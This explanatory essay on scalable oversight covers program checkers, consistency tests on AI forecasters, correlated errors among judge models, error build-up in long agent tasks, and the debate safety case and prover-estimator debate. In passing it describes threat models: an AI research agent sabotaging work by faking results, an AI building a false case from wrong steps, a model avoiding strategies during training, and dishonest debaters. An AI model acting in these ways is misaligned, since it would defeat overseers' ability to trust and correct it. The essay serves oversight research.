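Some errors can be caught without labels. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) introduced program checkers, which test a program's answer to one question by running the same program on related questions. The checker accepts if the program is always correct, and rejects with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong, however the program answers other questions. Because the checker does not look inside the program, the idea was attractive for programs that work well but that nobody has proved correct. The abstract of a research grant on Grantome lists checkers for "unproven heuristics" as a major goal.

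Suppose a program reports that two networks, A and B, have different structures. The checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks whether the result has the same structure as A. A correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked A. But if A and B have the same structure, the shuffled network contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess. The chance that it guesses correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

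In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that some programs can be used to correct their own mistakes. Their simplest example is a linear function, for which f(x + y) always equals f(x) + f(y), so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. If a program gives a wrong value at x, we can pick a random r, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract.

For example, take f(x) = 17x modulo 101, and suppose a program gets every value right except f(5), for which it returns 12. With r = 40, the program correctly gives f(45) = 58 and f(40) = 74. Subtracting gives 58 − 74 = −16, which is 85 modulo 101, the correct value of f(5).

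This works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, even though x is fixed. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that it gets at least one of the two values wrong is at most 2%. Taking the most common result of five attempts brings the chance of a wrong answer below one in 10,000 for every x, including those on which the program always fails.

A similar test can check whether the program is nearly linear. The tester picks random inputs x and y, and the pair fails if f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y). For functions on strings of bits, the lecture notes *Linearity Testing* prove that the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function is at most 4.5 times the share of pairs that fail. If 0.2% of pairs fail, the program matches a linear function on at least 99.1% of inputs.

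A program that passes the linearity test may still compute the wrong linear function. If it computes 18x modulo 101 instead of 17x, it passes for every pair of inputs but is wrong for every x except 0, and self-correction returns the same wrong values. A single correct value, such as f(1) = 17, would expose the mistake, because a linear function modulo 101 is determined by its value at 1. So the overseer needs some ground truth, but a tiny amount can be enough when the structure of the problem is known.

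Nobody knows of a comparable structure for learned heuristics, such as a sense of whether code is safe. Two code changes cannot be added together, and there is no known way to replace one suspicious change with two random ordinary ones whose verdicts would show whether the original is safe.

### Consistency tests on AI models

Even without such a structure, the correct answers to related questions often have to fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to look for mistakes in judgements that people can't check directly. It first tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, which scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score. In 200,000 random positions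 of this kind, doing so changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In each of those cases, at least one of the two scores must be wrong by more than 0.25, although the test doesn't show which.

Random testing understates how many failures an opponent could find. With four times as much computation per position, Leela's scores differed by more than 0.75 in about 0.01% of random positions. A search for inconsistent positions raised this to 0.09%.

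Language models did much worse than the chess program. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that various future events would happen and, separately, that they would not. In 10.9% of cases, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made the same suspects' criminal records worse.

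In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of inconsistency by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, someone who bets against both at those odds is sure to make money, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. They applied ten such checks to forecasts by eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

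More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but this depended heavily on the consistency check used. The most informative check tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equaled the probability of both. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the simpler check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks.

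In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched for the best set of bets against a model rather than checking one rule at a time. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would be in various ranges. In one example, a model gave 40.00% for a moderate fall, 38.33% for a moderate rise, and 81.67% for either. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor can buy those two bets, sell the third, and profit whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2.

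The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The ranking by consistency nearly matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, but a consistent forecaster can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Adding irrelevant details to the question could also make the inconsistency ten times as large.

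*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because every question has a known correct probability. For example, a model might read a news source's track record and estimate how likely a claim is to be true. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. By the law of total probability, these separate estimates determine what the direct answer should be.

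GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent of the seven models tested, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the two routes. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors (correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62), so an overseer could use the gap to decide which answers to examine first. But answers with small gaps could still be inaccurate. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 0.08 from its indirect estimates and 0.34 from the truth. Near a probability of 50%, these differences are about 2 and 8 percentage points.

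Rewording a question and averaging the answers removes only some inconsistencies. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from random variation between wordings, which averaging would reduce. Gemini's gaps varied about as much between wordings, but they were centered on values other than zero, so averaging would leave part of the inconsistency. Combining probabilities from several models in one argument can also create new contradictions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) took estimates from three models for the three possible outcomes of the 2026 election for governor of New York, and they added up to 134%.

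Making forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit on particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from forcing GPT-5.1's forecasts to be fully consistent. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking another language model to reconcile them worsened it by 4%.

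A model that Yuan and colleagues trained to reconcile the forecasts did better, removing more than 80% of the inconsistency and improving the Brier score by 9.3%. But the model learned from the actual outcomes of past events and also read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The contradictions showed where something was wrong, but the model needed other evidence to work out which forecast to change.

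In the software review, an overseer could describe the same code in two ways and check whether the AI gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ in 2% of cases, at least one verdict is wrong in each of those cases, so the average error rate across both descriptions is at least 1%. If they never differ, the AI may be right every time, or it may have misunderstood the web framework in the same way each time.

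### How many errors a deployment can afford

How low an error rate has to be depends on what the errors can do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work this out for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument that it will not cause unacceptable harm rests on four claims:

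1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
2. An agent that plays the game this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This error rate stays below an agreed limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Audits can provide some evidence for the second claim. For example, developers could test human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, although people who judge proofs well may not judge research plans well. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. They also note that debate may be unable to settle every question in AI research, because good research taste is hard to defend with explicit arguments.

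The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them, about ten, are bad. Buhl and colleagues treat each bad action as the most harmful one available to the agent. If sabotaging a paper unnoticed would take 100 such actions, ten are not enough. An audit of 3,000 cases that found no errors could support this error rate, if its labels were correct and its cases resembled those in the run.

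If a single bad action can cause a catastrophe, the same error rate is far too high. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad action in 10,000 would be over 99.99%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of at most one in a million, and certifying that rate takes about three million labeled cases. Collecting labels for potentially catastrophic actions may also be unsafe.

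An average can also hide how errors are distributed. If one run in ten contains 100 bad actions and the other nine contain none, the average is still 0.1%, but the agent can sabotage one paper in ten. The error rate therefore has to stay low within each run. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs and want to keep training the agent while it works. The developers would use debates to evaluate every action and would retrain the agent at regular intervals, so they would soon correct it if it started to behave worse.

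Retraining can only correct an error after it has happened. It works in what AI safety researchers call a low-stakes setting, where the most damage that decisions could do between one retraining and the next is small compared with everything at stake. If each mistake can cost at most $100 and the developers retrain after every 1,000 decisions, they can lose at most $100,000 before the correction. If one mistake can destroy everything at stake, even retraining after every decision would be too late. In such high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims both fail.

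Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to evaluate an agent's possible actions before it takes any, although they do not expect this to make high-stakes use safe by itself. They also don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case even when the stakes are low. One major gap is that nobody knows how to make sure a model explores the best strategies during training, because it could avoid some of them to keep training from reinforcing them.

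## How errors in trusted heuristics accumulate

An error rate that is acceptable for one judgement can be far too high for an argument that depends on many. Suppose that each of the 1,000 judgements in the software review is right 99.9% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the conclusion needs every judgement to be right. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

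### Chains in which every step has to hold

Under these assumptions, an argument with t steps, each right with probability p, holds with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to show that the longest argument that holds with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An argument with an even chance of holding can have about 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable and about 6,900 if each is 99.99% reliable. For the software review to hold with 99% probability, each judgement could be wrong only about once in 100,000 times. Confirming that rate with an audit would take about 300,000 labeled cases.

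Errors are rarely independent, but the union bound applies however they are related. Under this bound, the chance of at least one wrong step is at most the sum of the steps' individual error rates. For a review of 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% error rate, the sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Every review could contain an error even though each step is right 99.9% of the time. This would happen if each of 1,000 reviews had exactly one wrong step, at a different position each time. At the other extreme, all the errors could fall in one of the 1,000 reviews, and the other 999 would have none.

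When the steps' error rates add up to a small number, assuming independence hardly changes the estimate. For 1,000 steps that are each wrong once in 100,000 times, the union bound puts the chance of at least one error at no more than 1%, compared with 0.995% if errors are independent. The bound also shows where more checking would help. If 990 of the steps are each wrong once in a million times and the other ten are each wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is at most 5.1%, and those ten steps account for nearly all of it.

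These calculations assume that whoever builds the argument does not favor wrong steps. An AI that can choose from 100,000 judgements, 100 of them wrong, can build its whole case on those 100. Even an honest AI tends to pick out errors if it searches until it finds an argument for a particular conclusion, because any argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one error.

An error can also be harmless, as when the delete function requires an administrator's password anyway. In numerical estimates, errors can cancel out. Suppose the AI forecasts holiday traffic by adding up estimates for 100 regions of similar size, each typically off by 10%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the total is typically off by only about 1%. But if a shared cause makes the AI underestimate every region by 10%, the total is also 10% too low.

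### Trees and majority votes

In an argument with several levels, each conclusion becomes a subclaim of the next, so what matters is whether each level enlarges the errors it receives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with (ε, ρ)-stability. A step combines the answers to several subclaims, each of which has some probability of being true given the answers before it. The step is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing each of these probabilities by less than ε always changes the probability of the step's result by less than ρε. (The ε-robustness that spot checks need limits how many answers can be wrong, whereas stability limits how far probabilities can be off.)

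If ρ is below 1, errors cannot build up. With ε = 1% and ρ = ½, for example, errors of less than 1% in the subclaims cause an error of less than 0.5% in the result. That is within the 1% limit for the next level, so the error stays below 0.5% however many levels there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

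A step's error rate depends heavily on how it combines its subclaims. Suppose each subclaim is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be right fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A majority vote of eleven subclaims on the same question fails only if at least six are wrong. There are 462 ways to choose six out of eleven, and the six in any given set are all wrong with probability 10⁻¹², so the vote fails about 4 times in 10 billion.

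The gap widens over several levels. In a tree where every claim needs all ten of its subclaims, the error rises from 1% at the bottom to 9.6% one level up, 63% two levels up and 99.996% three levels up. If the overseer instead settles each bottom claim by a vote of eleven independent judgements, a conclusion that needs ten of these claims fails about 4 times in a billion. Voting again at the next level reduces the error further.

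So far, we have assumed that only the answers at the bottom can be wrong, but an AI can also make mistakes when it combines them or counts the votes. In 1956, John von Neumann showed that a computation can be reliable even if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. Now suppose there is no error correction, and each operation needs two correct inputs and fails by itself 0.1% of the time. After ten levels, the result depends on 1,023 operations, and the chance that at least one has failed is about 64%.

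Now suppose the system performs each operation three times, on separate copies of the inputs, and takes a majority vote that also fails 0.1% of the time. If each input is wrong 0.103% of the time, each copy of the operation is wrong at most about 0.31% of the time. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is then about 0.003%. Adding the vote's own 0.1% gives 0.103%, so the error stays the same at every level. It cannot fall below 0.1%, because nothing corrects the final vote. The method works only if the parts fail rarely enough and, above all, the copies fail independently.

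With separate copies at every level, ten levels of tripling require 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies of each input, although von Neumann also found a more efficient design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version of the method, with votes that never fail, to turn an unstable argument into a stable one. Their version needs κᵈ independent pieces of evidence for each judgement at the bottom, where κ is the number of votes at each level and d is the number of levels. Eleven votes at each of three levels would require 1,331 pieces.

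### Evidence that only looks independent

A shared cause of error can remove almost all the benefit of voting. Suppose each of the eleven judgements is still wrong 1% of the time, but half of those errors come from a common cause, such as documentation that misdescribes the web framework. When the documentation is wrong, all eleven judgements are wrong. The vote now fails 0.5% of the time, about 11 million times as often as with independent errors, and adding more votes that rely on the same documentation cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. The definition of stability does not cover this case, because if the first judgement is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 1% to about 50%.

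Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption about evidence, which they call s-supportedness. For an input of length n, every question in the argument that humans judge must have s other questions whose answers each indicate the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), even given the answers to the others. They chose this strict threshold for convenience. A constant such as 2/3 would also work, but it would require more evidence, by a factor proportional to log(n/ε).

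Evidence that an input cannot reach the delete function might include an engineer's reading of the code, an automated trace of how data moves through it, and a test that tries to send the input there. These methods can all fail, but usually for different reasons. Asking the same AI the question in eleven different wordings would produce answers that share most of their possible causes of error.

Asking the oracle more questions cannot verify s-supportedness. The overseer sees only the answers, and eleven people who agree may have reached the truth independently or may share a misconception. To tell these cases apart, the overseer has to know something about how the judgements were formed or compare them with ground truth. An audit has to test the votes together, so certifying a low error rate takes as many labeled cases for a panel as for a single judge. Multiplying the judges' separate error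 rates would need far fewer labeled cases, but it assumes that their errors are independent, which the answers alone cannot show.

In the debate protocol that uses stability, an honest AI needs stability to win, but an honest opponent can defeat a false argument without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this changes if the stability comes from voting. A panel whose errors are correlated can then vote confidently for a false claim, so safety also depends on the assumption that the voters' errors are independent, which the protocol does not check.

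AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five open questions about independence of evidence:

1. How can people tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent? The answer may differ between experimental data and conceptual argument.
2. What kind of independence do the proofs really need, and would a weaker one still give stability?
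3. On which topics does s-supportedness hold, and how could researchers test this?
4. Can oversight protocols settle disputes about independence themselves?
5. Would protocols that reason explicitly with Bayesian probabilities need less independence?

The fourth is tempting but could become circular, since a debate about whether evidence is independent also needs evidence.

AISI also asks for "threshold theorems" in natural language, similar to von Neumann's result for circuits. One difficulty is that most real arguments contain at least one step that voting does not protect from error. In the software review, the AI must first work out which parts of the service the change affects. If it gets this wrong, all the evidence it collects concerns the wrong parts. The agenda suggests that accidental mistakes at such steps may do less damage than deliberate ones, so an AI that avoids deliberate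 mistakes might need less stability, but nobody has yet made this idea precise.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Developers often have several AI models vote, hoping that different companies' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

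*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, with the more capable ones making more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

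Researchers often describe how much shared errors weaken a panel by calculating its effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In the example of the misleading documentation, r is about 0.5, so eleven votes are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above about two.

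Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven families make independent errors. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Some of these errors may reflect unclear items, because the correct answer was whatever most annotators chose and Kohli deliberately included items on which they disagreed. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

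Newer and more accurate models still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five weaker open models, each run with two styles of prompt, gave ten votes that were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Combining six leading models with the five open ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The first three judges alone were more accurate, at 93.3%, so the added independence did not make up for including weaker judges.

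Models also tend to make the same errors outside general benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote sometimes missed the correct answer because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

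The accuracy of a very large vote is limited by the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives this limit for repeated samples from one model, where additional samples only reinforce the model's most common answer. The average correlation between errors therefore does not by itself determine how well a vote will work. If a model is wrong 20% of the time on every hard question and never on easy ones, its errors are correlated, but voting can still remove nearly all of them. If it is wrong 80% of the time on a few questions, voting makes it wrong on those almost every time.

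A common statistical model of voting assumes that each judge's answer depends on a shared random factor and a private one, and that some values of the shared factor mislead most judges. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under this model, any positive correlation between judges leaves an error rate that adding more judges cannot remove. If judges are right 90% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation, the minimum error rate is about 3.5%.

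### Errors over long tasks

The simple formula for chains also assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects an error. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The longer text explained only part of this decline. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes later, apparently because it was continuing the pattern.

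Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. In September 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, though the task involved no difficult judgement. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every step, that would mean an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

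Voting at every step can extend such chains much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each move was handled separately, and the system sampled answers from the model until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong once in 1,000 times, a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first about once in a billion times, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

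The errors were not completely independent, however. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by throwing out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model was confused. They also gave the model a correct strategy, so each move had one clear answer. Their method needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, which nobody can guarantee when the model judges unfamiliar code.

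In more realistic work, errors tend to come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating computers through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software engineering rates stayed constant, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong overall. If errors at that rate were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would have none. Clustering raises that share to about 43%, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors.

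In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in terminal work. Software agents missed 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages revealed many of them, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but often could not tell whether they had fixed them. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught only about one in seven mistakes.

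*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, shows a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though sometimes very inefficiently (one had 468 building sites rejected before it placed seven). They had much more trouble remembering details when no error message prompted them.

Agents often fail to act on available evidence of a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs where agents used such evidence to recover, and the annotations are an AI's judgements.

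Outside reviewers could in principle supply the missing error signal. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as reviewers, and the best one found the first mistake in less than a third of failed runs. They also trained a much smaller model on human-labeled mistakes, and it did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task raised the success rate on one terminal benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%.

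That training needed people who could recognize the mistakes. In the software review, a failing test can expose a wrong version number, and the AI can then correct whatever it based on it. But if the AI wrongly judges that an input cannot reach the delete function, every ordinary test may still pass, so nothing prompts the AI to reconsider before an attacker finds the route.

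## Putting probabilities on steps nobody can check

An AI may have a good idea of how likely each step of a long argument is to be wrong without being able to say which step is wrong. In ordinary debate this doesn't help Bob, because he has to point to one step. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, lets him give probabilities instead, and Alice has to show where they are wrong. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a corrected version after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

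### The rules and the stakes

Alice, the prover, first says whether a claim is true, for example that a code change is safe. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
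3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a human judges the current claim, and this is the only human judgement in the debate.

Each round compares Bob's earlier probability with the result of the draw, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's probability, multiplied by that round's stake. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and "about right" earns nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob gives a claim 20% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 90%, Alice gains an average of 0.7 times the stake by saying "too low". In the last round, the human's verdict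 replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a small starting reward if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The stakes grow each round by a factor of ρ, the same ρ as in the protocol by Li and colleagues. It is about 4 for the vote in which two thirds of the papers support the claim. Here ρ means that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability they imply for the claim is off by at most ρε.

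With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the stakes are 1/64 for the starting reward, then 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. Suppose the claim is true and Alice says so, but Bob gives it only 20%. Alice's starting reward falls by 0.8/64, or 0.0125. To stay consistent, Bob also has to understate the probability of each subclaim, but only by 20 percentage points, and by only 5 one level further down. The human then finds that the last claim is true, Bob had given it 95%, and Alice gains 0.05. If Bob had switched to honest probabilities in the first round, she would have gained 0.8/16, also 0.05. Either way, Bob loses four times as much as he gained by lying. If every stake were 1, he would have gained 0.8 at the start and lost only 0.05 at the end.

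### One false subclaim in an unknown place

Now suppose the claim is false, but Alice says it is true and supports it with ten subclaims that all have to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and nine times out of ten he would challenge a true subclaim and lose.

Here, Bob can give the claim a probability of zero and say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true. Bob needs to be able to say how the subclaims are related, because if they were treated as independent, their 90% chances would imply a 35% chance that the claim is true, and Alice could collect a reward for the inconsistency.

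Alice must pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. It is true nine times as often as it is false, so on average she gains nothing, and saying "too high" does no better. With q subclaims, her expected gain is (1 − 1/q)(1/q) − (1/q)(1 − 1/q) = 0.

If Alice hides the flaw in the same way for three levels, the bottom level has 1,000 claims, and Bob gives the last one a 99.9% probability of being true. When the human finds it true, Alice gains 0.001, whereas the same verdict would have won her an ordinary debate.

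In this example, Bob knew that the main claim was false, as he would if Alice called a composite number prime. Often he will not know whether the main claim is true, but the proof requires only that Alice cannot tell his probabilities from the truth. About 90% of the subclaims to which Bob gives 90% should be true, and the same should hold for any subset of them that Alice can pick out, such as those about rare web frameworks. If only 60% of that subset were true, she could profit by choosing those subclaims and saying "too high".

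Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test Alice could run, the average score on the true answers and the average score on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities differ by less than δ. Alice can then gain less than 2δ per round on average, however she splits up her claims.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let V be Alice's total payoff from a debate. The soundness theorem states that for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob such that, on average over the questions they debate,

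E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

If Alice is always wrong, she earns at most η on average, even if her arguments are obfuscated. Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation.

The completeness theorem applies to questions where Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and has a stable argument, meaning one whose sensitivity is at most ρ at every split. An honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful. With ρ = 4 and two rounds (d = 2), that is 1/64.

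A third theorem applies if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to her best strategy given that Bob will respond with his best. Her answers are then right with probability above 1 − 5ε (1 − 4ε in the 2025 version). The theorem requires stability to hold on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, and Alice to be able to answer every subclaim on all but the same fraction. For ε = 1% in the same example, it guarantees accuracy above 95% and allows each condition to fail on only one question in 6,400. The allowance is so small because an honest Alice may lose far more in one bad debate than she earns in a normal one.

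All of this concerns averages over many debates. The payoff from a single debate is only loosely related to whether Alice was right, so an overseer cannot use it to decide whether to accept her answer. The protocol is meant for training, where it should make honesty the better strategy overall.

### An estimator that exists but may be hard to find

The soundness theorem describes Bob as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, each of which may also consult Alice's model. For a question of n bits, its size is on the order of

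q · 2³ᵠ · n · d²/η².

The exponential factor, which was 2²ᵠ in the 2025 version, arises because Bob has to represent probabilities for all 2ᵠ combinations of answers. The current factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. For a vote among 99 papers it is about 10⁸⁹, so Alice would have to split such a vote into small groups. The last factor, 1/η², is also large because η has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. It is about 41 million when η is 1/6,400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Bob's effort comparable to Alice's, which is correct in the sense that his effort grows only polynomially when q is fixed. These are upper bounds, and a trained neural network might need far less.

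The larger difficulty is finding this circuit. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability. Whenever one of Alice's tests can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof shifts them in the direction the test reveals. This takes at most on the order of 2ᵠ/δ² shifts, so the finished Bob is not too large. But every shift uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The paper acknowledges that this procedure "cannot be run". It proves that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

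Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average payoff, since it will fall below a known threshold if she has no stable arguments that she can answer for. However, a dishonest Alice can also earn a high payoff if Bob has not learned to estimate well. A high payoff is reassuring only with separate evidence that Bob is close to his best response.

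The weighted random challenges that Li and colleagues later proposed avoid this search, because Bob does not have to estimate anything. The method's guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Since the two protocols need a similar number of debates, random challenges would, at least in theory, work as well as prover-estimator debate on any argument sturdy enough for it.

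### True arguments that the protocol rejects

In the software review, Bob would use his learned sense of code to estimate how likely it is that an input can reach the delete function, without having to find the route. Alice would gain only if she knew better than he did. Calibrated probabilities, where claims given 90% turn out to be true 90% of the time, can therefore substitute for a check on a heuristic step.

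But Bob can express the same doubt about a true argument. Suppose Alice's ten subclaims are all true, each rests on ten more, and so on for three levels. Bob can still deny the main claim and say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom is false. If the stakes assume ρ = 4, he gains 1/256, or about 0.004, at the start by denying the claim and loses 0.001 at the end, so he benefits overall.

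When ten subclaims all have to hold, the real ρ is 10. Setting the stakes for that value would make lying unprofitable for Bob, but an honest Alice would then earn only one ten-thousandth per debate. Bob would need far more computation to keep a dishonest Alice's payoff below that, and the protocol would lose its advantage over exploring the whole tree.

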